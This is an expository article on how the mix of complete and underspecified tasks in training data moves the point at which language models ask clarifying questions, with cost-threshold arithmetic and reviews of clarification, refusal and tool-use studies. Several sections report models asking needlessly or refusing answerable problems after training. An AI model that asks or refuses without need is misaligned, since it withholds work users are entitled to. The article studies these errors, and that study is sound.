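# Mixing fully specified and underspecified tasks to teach language models when not to ask

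## Why a model must also practise on tasks that need no question

Language models now book travel, edit code and fill in forms as well as answer questions. People often leave details out of their requests, and a model that notices can ask before it acts. But questions take up the user's time, and many requests can be carried out without them. Researchers therefore try to train models to ask only when the answer would change what the model does next. How well this works depends heavily on the tasks a model practises on, especially how many lack a detail and how many are complete.

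### Two kinds of request and two errors

The request "Book the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Vienna on 12 March, one adult, hand luggage only" is a *fully specified task*, because the request and its available context contain everything needed to do what the user wants. Without the date, it would be an *underspecified task*, which lacks a detail that changes the right result and that the user could supply. The request doesn't need to name an airline, because the user wants whichever one offers the cheapest direct flight. If the model can open the user's calendar and finds "Vienna, 12 March" there, the request is fully specified even without the date.

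An *episode* is one training run through such a task, from the request to the final booking, including any questions and replies. If a detail is missing and the model guesses, it may buy a ticket for the wrong day. The model can also make the mistake of asking when nothing is missing, which makes the user repeat a date that was in the first message.

Suppose a model receives 100 tasks, and 40 of them are underspecified because they lack a date. The *base rate* of underspecified tasks is then 40%. The model asks a question on 30 of those 40 tasks and on 6 of the 60 fully specified ones. Its *ask recall*, the fraction of underspecified tasks on which it asks, is 75%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the fraction of fully specified tasks on which it asks, is 10%. Its *ask precision*, the fraction of its questions that are on underspecified tasks, is 30 out of 36, or 83%.

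Ask recall alone is not enough to show what a model has learned, because it can rise for two reasons. The model may have lowered its *asking threshold*, the probability of a missing detail above which it asks instead of proceeding. In that case, false alarms rise along with recall. Or the model may have improved its *discrimination*, the ability to tell complete tasks from incomplete ones, whatever its threshold. Recall can rise without extra false alarms only if discrimination improves.

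Changing the prompt mostly changes how often a model asks, whether or not the task needs a question. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, an instruction that encouraged questions led models to ask often on both ambiguous and complete tasks. An instruction that discouraged questions removed most of the needless ones, but also many that the models should have asked. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, likewise found that prompted models either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Researchers have therefore become interested in training models to judge when to ask.

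### What one-sided practice teaches

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate example responses. Each example pairs a request with the right next step, either a question or an action, and training raises the probability that the model produces that step. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) points out that this method treats a needless question and a wrong answer alike, as mismatches with the example.

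*Reinforcement learning* scores the model's own attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It needs only a score for each episode, not an example response for every step, and the score can penalise a wrong booking more than a needless question.

During those attempts, a *simulated user* answers the model's questions. This is a program, usually a language model, that knows the withheld detail. For instance, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, gave the model a vague request and the simulated user the precise original. Simulated users can also be simpler scripted programs, while *MIMESIS* (2026) uses language models specially trained on human conversations to behave like real users.

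Suppose every training request lacks its date. The *underspecified share*, the fraction of training episodes that are underspecified, is then 100%. Under supervised fine-tuning, every example response starts with a question, so a model that always asks makes no mistakes about whether to ask. Under reinforcement learning, attempts that ask always outscore attempts that guess. In both cases, the score never depends on whether the request includes a date, so training doesn't teach the model to check for one before deciding whether to ask. It can still teach the model what to ask about, because the model has to read the request to word a sensible question.

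The reverse happens when none of the tasks are underspecified. Acting immediately is always right and asking a question can only waste a turn, so a model loses nothing by never checking for missing information.

This argument shows what the data fails to teach, but it doesn't prove that the model will end up asking about everything or about nothing, since the model may keep some of the ability to detect gaps that it had before this training. How much it keeps has to be measured, and there is a good measurement for a related behaviour, refusing to answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics problems that were all solvable. They then tested the models on questions without a determinate answer, including problems from which they had deleted a condition or made one vague. The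 correct response to these questions was "I don't know". Training cut refusal rates, in some cases by 80% or more, and afterwards the models refused to answer between 0% and 16% of these questions, depending on the model and the test set.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. One 7-billion-parameter model went from refusing 2% of their unanswerable test problems to refusing 90%, but its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest of the four models hardly changed, going from refusing 0% of the unanswerable test problems to refusing 1%. I would not expect these percentages to carry over to asking questions, because a refusal ends the episode whereas a question continues it.

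 Still, the cause is the one described above: while every problem had a solution, a refusal never scored.

### Early experiments with and without questions

Researchers saw the effects of one-sided practice well before today's models. In *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) built a simulator in which a teacher asks a small neural network, the student, questions about films. They spoiled each task in one of several ways. In some, the teacher's question contained misspellings the student had never seen ("Which movvie did Tom Hanks sttar in?"), and in others the student's store of facts lacked the one it needed. If the student asked for help, it got a paraphrase without the misspellings, or the missing fact.

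They trained models on three sets of dialogues. In the first, the student always answered immediately, in the second it always asked before answering, and in the third it asked half the time. They then tested each model twice, once with questions forbidden and once with a question before every answer. The table gives the share of correct final answers on two of the nine tasks.

| Training dialogues | Misspelt question, no asking | Misspelt question, asks first | Missing fact, no asking | Missing fact, asks first |
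|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 75.4% | 72.6% | 33.9% | 25.1% |
| Always ask | 64.0% | 88.9% | 15.4% | 88.4% |
| Ask half the time | 75.1% | 84.6% | 29.8% | 88.6% |

Models that had always asked questions in training did worst when they could not ask, behind even models that had never asked. Li and colleagues compare them to a student who depends on the teacher's help and then struggles in the exam. The pattern held when people recruited online wrote the teacher's side of some 10,000 training dialogues. On the missing-fact task with questions forbidden, models trained to always ask scored 13.7%, while those trained never to ask scored 30.8%. Models trained on a mix of both did nearly as well as the best models, whether or not they could ask during the test.

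Every task in the experiment was flawed, and only the student's behaviour varied, so the third row doesn't prove that mixing complete and incomplete tasks works. The tests also fixed in advance whether the student asked, so they measure how well it answers with or without help, not whether it can choose when to ask.

A second experiment in the same work comes closer. It used reinforcement learning to teach the student whether to ask, with a penalty for each question. A "good" student received only intact tasks, a "poor" one only flawed tasks, and a "medium" one an even mixture, which in today's terms is an underspecified share of 50%. On a misspelling task, the good student had no need to ask, while the poor student always asked as long as the penalty was small. The published curves show only each student's overall rate of asking, so they don't show whether the medium student asked on the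 flawed tasks or the intact ones.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) tested that choice in *CLAM*. They called the goal *selective clarification*, which means answering clear questions directly and asking about ambiguous ones. To measure it, they made 200 *matched pairs*, each with two versions of one task that differ only in whether a key detail is present. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" A second language model played the user, with the full question in its prompt. When checked by hand, 98.8% of its clarifications on these questions were correct.

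Their method involved no training. They used a prompt with a few labelled examples to have the model classify each question as ambiguous or not, and another prompt to have it write a clarifying question for the ambiguous ones. They multiplied the credit for a correct answer by 0.8 if the model had asked needlessly. By default, the model almost never asked, and it scored 34.3%. It scored 48.3% when it always asked and 54.4% when it asked selectively.

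Without the deduction, the last two figures are 53.5% and 54.8%, so nearly all of the advantage of selective asking comes from the penalty for needless questions. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the value of 0.8 is arbitrary, though selective asking led at every value they tried. If a needless question carries no penalty, a score based on final answers can barely separate a model that chooses well when to ask from one that asks every time.

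### Both errors in recent models

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries. In one condition, they asked the model to judge whether the question was ambiguous. In the other, they asked it to answer the question and recorded how often it asked the user a clarifying question.

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, and GPT-4 recognised 15%. When answering the same questions, the ten models asked for clarification on between 0.2% and 4.9% of them. GPT-4o had the widest gap, recognising 80.3% and asking about 0.5%. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages generally lowered the rate of asking further. Some of the gap must come from the set-up, since the prompt in the second condition told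 the models to answer, but the gap is very large.

The word "knowing" in the title is a little generous, however. Apart from GPT-4, the models also labelled between 30% and 68% of the *clear* questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two kinds, applying the label to 69.7% of ambiguous questions and 68.2% of clear ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest gap, at 54.8% against 30.4%. AmbigQA is a hard test of this, and Kuhn and colleagues had chosen not to use it because many of its ambiguities appear only after a look at Wikipedia. Even so, the figures suggest that if these models acted on their own judgements, they would ask far more often, but a large share of their questions would go to users who had left nothing out.

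These are older models, but newer ones make both errors too. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, gave nine models 74 browser tasks, each in its original wording and as rewritten by simulated users who often dropped requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question on 23.0% of the rewritten requests and 21.1% of the originals. The second figure is only eight of 38 tasks, but the similar rates give little sign that the missing requirements prompted the questions. Seven of the nine models asked on fewer than 5% of the rewritten information requests. Across all models and tasks, 24% of the 609 questions concerned something the user had omitted, and 53% concerned something the user had already stated.

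Tang, Fan and colleagues found much the same on planning problems such as staff rosters (*From Questions to Decisions*, 2026). Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32–41% of similarly worded facts that did not. The balance of errors also varies by developer. In *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with details removed, GPT-5.2 stood out for asking too much and the Gemini models for asking too little.

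A needless question can make a model fail a task it would otherwise complete. To test the effect of asking, Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. On 36 action tasks whose instructions were already complete, the completion rate fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five tasks went from success to failure and one went from failure to success, so the estimate is rough. In all five failures, the simulated user replied with a constraint that was not in the original instruction, such as a year for which the website had no data, and the model followed it. A better simulated user would have caused fewer failures, though real people also misremember dates.

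## How the training share moves the point at which a model asks

How readily a model should ask depends on how the effort of answering its question compares with the effort of fixing a wrong guess. For example, a user can answer a question about the travel date in a few seconds, but a ticket for the wrong day has to be rebooked. Training should aim for the level of asking that this comparison justifies, and the share of underspecified tasks in the training data can move a model towards that level or away from it.

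### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a question carries a penalty of q for the user, a wrong guess carries a penalty of w, and the answer always settles the matter. Let p be the probability that a needed detail is missing. Asking always incurs q, while proceeding incurs w only if a detail is missing, so the expected penalty for proceeding is p × w. Asking is better when p × w exceeds q, or when p exceeds q/w. If a wrong booking is five times as bad as a question (q = 1, w = 5), the model should ask whenever p is above 20%.

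Under this rule, the model asks about many requests that are probably complete. When a request has a 30% chance of being underspecified, asking is still the better choice, even though seven in ten such questions are unnecessary.

The threshold rises if the model's guesses sometimes succeed or the user's answers sometimes fail to help. A model that guesses the missing date correctly half the time has an average loss of 2.5 instead of 5, which puts the threshold at 40%. If guesses always fail but the user's answer helps only four times in five, the threshold is 25%.

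Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for choosing between two actions from the costs of the four possible outcomes. A cost of q for both outcomes of asking, w for a wrong guess and 0 for correctly proceeding gives q/w again. Both outcomes of asking get q because a question takes up the same few seconds whether or not the user left something out. Penalising only needless questions, as Kuhn and colleagues did in their score, gives q/(q + w) instead, or about 17%. Elkan criticises the same kind of accounting in a well-known data set on bank loans. Its cost table charged 1 for refusing a good customer and nothing for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same in both cases.

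The idea of using expected value to decide whether to act or ask is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing are straight lines when plotted against that probability, and the threshold for acting is where they cross. LookOut could do nothing, fill in the appointment, or ask the user first when it was less confident.

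A single threshold suits only tasks with similar stakes. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much the answer to each possible question would improve the final decision, and ask only if the improvement exceeded the penalty for asking. One test mixed animal-guessing games, where a correct answer was worth 1, with medical diagnoses, where it was worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, this method reached a utility of 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. More generally, according to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a fixed probability threshold is guaranteed to be optimal only if the benefit of acting rises with the probability and the other features of the choice are constant or properly averaged out.

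The value of a detail also depends on the user's purpose. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) give the example of a picture of a family at breakfast, where the wood of the table matters if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. The value of q can vary too. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies no penalty to messages within a word budget and an increasing penalty beyond it. The 20% used below therefore applies to one kind of task with similar stakes throughout, such as booking flights.

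People seem to follow roughly this rule. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 120 people how likely they would be to ask a question or act in various scenarios. In one, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Across the scenarios, going from one option to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, and adding a third did not raise it further. A threshold would predict this pattern, since a guess between two cabinets already fails half the time. When mistakes were serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating for asking was only about 4 points higher.

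### How the share changes the model's estimates

The effect of the training share is easiest to see in odds. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, one underspecified request for every nine fully specified ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a particular request lacks a detail are these overall odds multiplied by a second number, the likelihood ratio. This is how much more common such a request is among underspecified tasks than among fully specified ones. Changing the training share changes the overall odds and leaves the likelihood ratio alone. So a model that learns the frequencies in its training data correctly ends up with

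odds learned = real-use odds for that request × (odds of the training share ÷ odds of the base rate).

If 50% of the training tasks are underspecified, the odds that a task lacks a detail are 1 to 1 in training, nine times the odds of 1 to 9 in real use. The model's estimates of these odds are then nine times too high for every request. For example, it gives a 50% chance of a missing detail when the chance in real use is 10%.

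A model trained by imitation that always takes its likelier option will ask once it estimates a probability above 50% that the task is underspecified. After training on a 50% share of underspecified tasks, it starts asking at a real probability of 10% instead of the target 20%, so it asks too readily. To make it start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the training data should multiply the real odds of underspecification by four. Those odds are 1 to 9 across all tasks, so the training odds should be 4 to 9, which is a share of 4/13, or about 31%.

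| Underspecified share in training | Odds multiplied by | Real probability at which the model starts asking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 2.25 | 31% |
| 31% | 4 | 20% |
| 50% | 9 | 10% |
| 90% | 81 | 1.2% |

In the first row, the training data matches the base rate, and the model learns to ask only when a detail is more likely missing than not. That would be right if a wrong guess were only twice as bad as a question.

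Elkan proved the general version of this result. The theorem, as Zhou and Liu (2006), in *On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning*, restate it, concerns a learner that normally decides at a probability p₀ and should decide at p* instead. To achieve this, one multiplies the number of negative examples in the training set by

p*/(1 − p*) × (1 − p₀)/p₀.

Here the negative examples are the fully specified tasks. The imitating model starts asking at 50%, so the second fraction is 1, and a target of 20% makes the first fraction 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. From 1,000 real requests with a 10% base rate, a developer would keep all 100 underspecified ones and a quarter of the other 900. Of the 325 tasks left, 31% are underspecified. Keeping every task but giving each fully specified one a quarter of the weight has the same effect in theory. Elkan warns that discarding tasks non-randomly can introduce bias,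 for instance if most of the discarded tasks are long.

To see how the share affects the two errors, suppose the 1,000 requests fall into four groups, and a model cannot tell the requests within a group apart without opening the user's calendar.

| How the request gives the date | Requests | Lacking a needed detail | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| "Next Friday" | 120 | 18 | 15% |
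| By an event ("for the conference") | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Not at all | 80 | 45 | 56% |

If guesses always fail when a detail is missing, a 10% training share leads the model to ask only about the last group. At 31%, the model also asks about the group that mentions an event, and at 50%, it also asks about "next Friday".

| Training share | Ask recall | False-alarm rate | Total cost (question = 1, wrong guess = 5) |
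|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 4% | 355 |
| 31% | 75% | 12% | 305 |
| 50% | 93% | 23% | 335 |

Never asking would give a total penalty of 500, and always asking would give 1,000. The 31% share is the best of the three, but the penalty with the 50% share is only about 10% higher, so a developer who is unsure of the base rate need not worry much about an error of a few percentage points.

LookOut may have had this problem in the 1990s. Horvitz reports training it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If only one in ten of a user's real messages concerned a meeting, a program that learned the training proportions would have overestimated the odds ninefold.

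### Where the calculation holds

The share matters most for requests that look alike to the model but differ in whether a detail is missing, because the model's choice to ask or proceed changes only for these. If a request seems to spell out everything and the real probability that a detail is missing is 0.1%, multiplying the odds by nine raises that probability to just under 1%, and the model still proceeds. If a request is obviously incomplete, the model asks under almost any mixture.

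The thresholds above also hold only if the model always takes its likelier option. Language models usually sample their responses, so with an estimate of 30%, the model asks about 30% of the time. In the example, a 50% share would raise the first group's probability from 1% to one in twelve, and a sampling model would ask a question in response to about 58 of those 700 requests. Lower sampling temperatures favour the likelier option and bring the behaviour closer to a sharp threshold. Tsvilodub and colleagues also modelled people's choices with a smooth curve, in which the probability of asking rises gradually as the expected loss from acting grows.

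Another assumption is that the model is calibrated, meaning that its estimates match the frequencies in its training data. Bayes' rule gives the true probabilities for each share, but a given model may not learn them. Elkan argues that changing the class balance has little effect on the classifiers produced by two learning methods that were standard at the time, Bayesian and decision tree learning. Neural networks learn differently, so this result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason to measure a trained model's threshold instead of relying on the formula.

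Elkan's proof also assumes that only the proportion of underspecified to fully specified tasks differs between training and real use, and that tasks of each kind look the same in both. A developer who makes underspecified tasks by deleting the date from polished requests may break this assumption, because people who forget the date often write less polished requests.

The threshold also depends on where the model is used. If the model trained on a 31% share is moved, without retraining, from a service where 10% of requests are underspecified to one where 30% are, it starts asking only when the real probability that a request is underspecified reaches 49%. It is then too reluctant to ask, because the share in its training data no longer exceeds the real rate by enough.

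The theorem covers only two classes, but a real training set may contain complete tasks alongside several kinds of missing detail, each with its own error penalty. Zhou and Liu show that changing the shares alone cannot always solve this problem. The penalties for confusing any two classes fix the ratio of their weights. With three classes, two of these ratios determine the third, which may differ from the ratio required by the penalties. In such cases, Zhou and Liu split the problem into pairs of classes and combine the decisions by vote.

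### A different threshold or better discrimination

In the booking example, raising the training share from 10% to 50% more than doubled ask recall, but the model became no better at recognising incomplete requests. It sorted requests into the same four groups at every share and asked about more of those groups as the share rose. On a plot of recall against the false-alarm rate, the three results lie on one curve, and changing the training share moves the model along it.

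Suppose a second model does open the calendar. It finds the date for 80 of the complete "next Friday" requests, 60 of the complete ones that mention an event, and 25 of the complete ones with no date. It can safely group these 165 requests with those that give the date in full. The grouping of the underspecified requests doesn't change, and the second model's curve lies well above the first's.

| Groups the model asks about | Ask recall (both models) | False-alarm rate, first model | False-alarm rate, second model |
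|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 45% | 4% | 1% |
| No date, event | 75% | 12% | 2% |
| No date, event, "next Friday" | 93% | 23% | 5% |

The second model discriminates better than the first, and changing the first model's threshold could not have improved its discrimination. The second model is also less sensitive to the training share. With a 31% or 50% share, it asks about the last three groups, at a total cost of 170. With a 10% share, its cost is 220, still well below the first model's best result of 305.

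Published results often mix the effects of a lower threshold for asking and better discrimination. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li and colleagues trained two sizes of model, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to ask about ambiguous questions on financial tables. The smaller model asked on 54% of ambiguous questions and 18% of clear ones, and the larger on 87% and 26%. The larger model's recall was 33 points higher, but it also gave more false alarms, so some of the gain could come from a lower threshold. Each model provides only one point on its curve of recall against false alarms, so separating the effects requires an assumption about the curve's shape. A common assumption is that the model's evidence for a missing detail follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of question. On that assumption, the smaller model would reach a recall of about 65% if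 its threshold were lowered until it gave false alarms on 26% of clear questions. About 11 of the 33 points would then come from the threshold and about 22 from better discrimination.

The training share can also affect discrimination, though the theorem does not cover this. A researcher reported in KDnuggets (2001), a data-mining newsletter, that for data sets of a fixed size, a class ratio close to 1:1 generally maximises the area under the curve of recall against false alarms, a standard measure of discrimination. This makes sense when examples are limited, because a set of 1,000 tasks with 10% of them underspecified contains only 100 examples of a missing detail.

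Extreme mixtures may do the opposite. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on chest X-rays and gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of other conditions, to reflect the danger of missing it. They compared this with training without weights and adjusting the predictions afterwards. The second method had a lower average loss on the weighted measure, 0.749 against 0.805. The effect on final diagnoses was smaller, and for two of the four conditions they tested there was no average difference. They explain that under heavy weighting a model does well by predicting pneumonia for nearly every image, so it gains little from learning to tell the images apart. A 90% share in the booking example would multiply the odds by 81, close to their weight of 99.

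Both findings support choosing a share from which the model learns well, then correcting the threshold after training, as Elkan also recommends. After training on a 50% share, the booking model should ask only when its own estimate exceeds 69%, which corresponds to 20% in real use. This correction requires access to the model's probability of asking and a reasonable estimate of the base rate. If a product only samples text from the model, the threshold depends more on the training share, and developers have to find the best mixture by measuring how different shares perform.

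### Why reinforcement learning differs

The 50% cutoff applies only to imitation learning, because in reinforcement learning the threshold depends on the rewards as well as the training share. If a question loses 1 point and a wrong guess loses 5, the best policy is to ask when the probability of a missing detail in the training data exceeds 20%. For the threshold to be the same in real use, the training share should equal the base rate of 10%.

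With the 31% share that suited the imitating model, the reward and the mixture would now both account for the same trade-off, and the model's threshold in real use would fall to about 6%. With a 50% share, it would fall to less than 3%. A developer who wants an even mixture can compensate by changing the rewards. But no reward can compensate for a share of 100%, which Pranav M R and colleagues use by hiding at least one detail in every training request.

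The reward strongly affected whether Li and colleagues' models asked. Only 16% of the training questions in their financial data set were ambiguous, and after supervised fine-tuning alone, the models never asked. The low share could explain this, but the examples for that stage were curated separately, so the 16% may not apply to them. Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a bonus for asking about ambiguous questions and a penalty for each kind of error, and the larger model's recall rose from zero to the 87% described above. When they removed the bonus and penalties, recall fell sharply.

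In reinforcement learning, the share also determines how many useful comparisons each kind of task supplies. Many of these methods, including Li and colleagues', use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all the attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

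Suppose a model starts out asking on just 2% of its attempts and makes five attempts at each task in a batch of 64. It will ask at least once on only about one task in ten. If 10% of the tasks are underspecified, the batch will contain on average 0.6 underspecified tasks where the model can learn that asking raises its reward, and 5.5 fully specified tasks where it learns that asking lowers it. With a 50% share, there are about three of each. So even where a 10% share would give the right final policy, the model may stop asking before it has seen enough cases in which asking helps.

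Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the intended ratio between the penalties for guessing wrongly and for asking. For example, if one attempt at an underspecified task asks and scores −1 while four guess wrongly and score −5, the attempt that asked gets an advantage of +2. If one attempt at a fully specified task asks and scores −1 while four proceed and score 0, the attempt that asked gets −2. The two advantages are equal in size, although the penalty for a wrong guess is five times the penalty for a question. If asking is the only thing that varies within the groups, the cutoff therefore returns to 50% of the training data, as in imitation. Differences in answer quality would make this cancellation less complete. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) omits the division, which preserves the difference in penalties.

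Huang and colleagues also point out that the value of a question changes during training because it depends on how well the model uses the answer. With q = 1 and w = 5, a model that can use only one answer in five gains nothing by asking, even when it is certain that a detail is missing. Training at that stage discourages questions whatever the training share. Their method therefore repeatedly compares attempts that ask with attempts that continue from the same point without asking, and uses the results to update a separate estimate of each question's value. In all six settings tested, updating the estimate as the model learned gave a higher average score than keeping the initial one.

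## Choosing the share of underspecified tasks

The resampling formula gives a share of about 31% for the booking example, but it assumes a calibrated model and a known base rate. Several research groups have instead trained the same model on different mixtures and kept the mixture that worked best. The shares they chose range from about 10% to 50%. Much of this evidence comes from models that learned to refuse rather than to ask, and the groups measured success differently.

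### Mathematics problems with a missing fact

In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on mathematics problems, some of which were missing a sentence needed to solve them. If the model answered "insufficient information", the training program supplied the missing sentence and the model could continue. This method, called GRIL, gives a model practice in noticing a gap and using the reply, but not in wording a question.

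The paper calls an even mix of incomplete and complete problems critical because it avoids the one-sided practice described earlier. An appendix compares three shares of incomplete problems.

| Underspecified share | Gaps detected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87.3% | 65.0% |
| 40% | 97.3% | 60.1% |
| 50% | 95.5% | 62.2% |

The model trained on a 30% share detected the fewest gaps but solved the most problems. Qiu and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to the share, which seems inconsistent with calling an even mixture critical. But their argument for balance only rules out shares near 0% and 100%, and they tested no shares that extreme.

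Some of the variation is probably noise. The default set-up, with a 50% share, seems to appear in two other appendix tables, where it detects 90.8% and 93.6% of gaps instead of 95.5%, so the two-point difference between the 40% and 50% shares means little. Detection at 30% is below that range, and the drop may be real. The higher success at 30% may also be real, because the three default results for problems solved are within half a point of one another. However, if the test used the paper's main set of 865 problems, sampling error alone is about 3 points either way.

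A model can rarely solve one of these problems without the missing sentence, so dividing the solved rate by the detection rate shows roughly how often it succeeded once it had that sentence. This gives 74% at a 30% share, 62% at 40% and 65% at 50%. The 30% figure may be highest because that mixture had more complete problems, which gave the model more practice at solving, or because the gaps the model missed were in problems it would have got wrong anyway.

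The appendix table doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so it can't show whether a higher share makes the model ask too much. The extra detection at 40% could come from a lower asking threshold, better discrimination or both. A separate test used equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems to evaluate models trained on the default even mixture. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had a recall of 86.1% and a precision of 96.1%, which imply a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%, up from 2.2% before training. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives 1.7%, down from 2.5%. An even mixture didn't teach these models to ask about everything, though the training also penalised needless requests. The effect of the share on false alarms remains unknown without the same measurements at 30% and 40%.

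### Unanswerable questions

Song and colleagues tested a much wider range in their work on refusals, replacing 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of about 40,000 mathematics problems with unanswerable versions. The table gives approximate averages over several test sets.

| Model | Refusals at 0–1% share | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | Accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | under 20% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 55% at a 0% share, 45% at 50% |
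| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% | 50–53% at every share |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20–25% | 75% | not stated | 98% | 36% at a 0% share, 25% at 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 15% | 90% | 95% | 49% at shares of 1–30%, 43% at 50% |

A 1% share, or about 400 problems, made almost no difference to any model. Three of the four learned most of the behaviour at 10%, but the smallest needed 30%. A developer who tested that model only at 10% might have concluded that it couldn't learn to refuse.

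At a 10% share, average accuracy on five sets of solvable problems fell by 2 to 4 points. Much of this drop came from a single set of 40 competition problems, on which the smallest model lost 10 points even though it had barely begun to refuse. Excessive caution can't explain that loss, so some of the average drop at 10% is probably noise. At a 50% share, two models lost about 10 points, which is less likely to be noise.

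The scoring helps to explain those losses. A model scored 1 for a correct solution or a justified refusal, and 0 for anything else. Let p be the probability that a problem is unanswerable and c the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Refusing scores p on average and answering scores (1 − p) × c, so refusing is better when p/(1 − p) exceeds c. A model that solves 36% of answerable problems should therefore refuse whenever p is above 26%. If it can't tell whether a problem is answerable, its best estimate of p is the share of unanswerable problems in training. That estimate is below the cutoff with a 10% share and well above it with a 50% share. The cutoff is lower for weaker solvers, which fits the result that Llama, the least accurate of the four models, lost the most.

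The accuracy lost at a 50% share of refusal examples may overstate the harm from a similar share of underspecified tasks, because a needless question doesn't end the episode as a refusal does. But a useful question has to name the missing detail, unlike the fixed phrase "I don't know", so a share large enough to teach refusal may be too small to teach good questions.

In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 12-billion-parameter model to answer bank customers' questions from retrieved documents, and to say "I don't know" if the documents lacked the answer. They tried ratios from 10% to 30% in steps of two points and preferred 22%. They report that recall (the fraction of answerable questions that the model answers) fell sharply beyond 26%, which means that false refusals rose. They do not give results for each ratio.

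Katerenchuk and colleagues describe the 22% as a share of the training mixture, but it is probably the ratio of refusal examples to all other examples. Their data contains 17,795 refusal examples out of 98,648, which is 18%, while dividing 17,795 by the other 80,853 examples gives 22.0%. If they calculated all their percentages this way, the shares they tested actually ranged from 9% to 23%, and the decline began at about 21%.

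### Requests that no tool can serve

Similarly, models that use tools, such as a weather service or a booking system, should call a tool only if a suitable one is available and the request contains the information the tool needs.

In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) made unservable requests by removing the correct tool from the list offered to the model, so that the right output was an empty list. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on sets of 10,000 examples, varying the share of unservable requests. As the share rose, the model got better at recognising that no tool fitted and worse at making correct calls. Its overall score peaked when the share was about 10%. They warn that the best share may change with the model and the data.

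The best share would also change with the benchmark. The overall score is a weighted average over several categories of task, and a benchmark with more weight on unservable requests would favour a share above 10%. Similarly, the best share for a product depends on its base rate.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) addresses asking more directly. In some of its examples, no tool fits and the model should say so. In others, the request lacks a value that the tool requires, and the model should ask for it. The best overall results came from using twice as many tool-calling examples as examples of the other two kinds combined, so a third of the examples called for declining or asking. If those were split evenly, as in the released training set, about 17% of all the examples were underspecified.

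Ross and colleagues publish no results for the other ratios they tried. With the extra examples, their 4-billion-parameter model's combined score over the different kinds of response rose from 29.7 to 48.1, but its accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those calls fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. They then switched to preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses to the same request. The larger model recovered to 62.5% on ordinary calls and also improved its combined score, so some of the earlier drop in accuracy was due to the training method rather than the mixture.

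### The shares that researchers use

In many training sets, nobody chose the share of underspecified tasks. Li and colleagues trained on three existing data sets and kept the proportion of ambiguous questions in each. In *Listen, Think, and Understand*, Gong, Luo and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 3.7 million questions about audio clips, and about 6.5% could not be answered from the information provided. They kept these questions to teach a model to recognise what it doesn't know.

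| Training data | Right response to the incomplete or unservable tasks | Share | Origin of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, search questions (Li and colleagues) | Ask | 79% | Existing data set |
| Mathematics problems (Qiu and colleagues) | Ask | 50% | Chosen for balance |
| Tool requests, basic set (Ross and colleagues) | Ask | 33%, plus 33% to decline | Equal numbers of three responses |
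| Tool requests, preference set (Ross and colleagues) | Ask | 29%, plus 29% to decline | More tool calls, to avoid excess caution |
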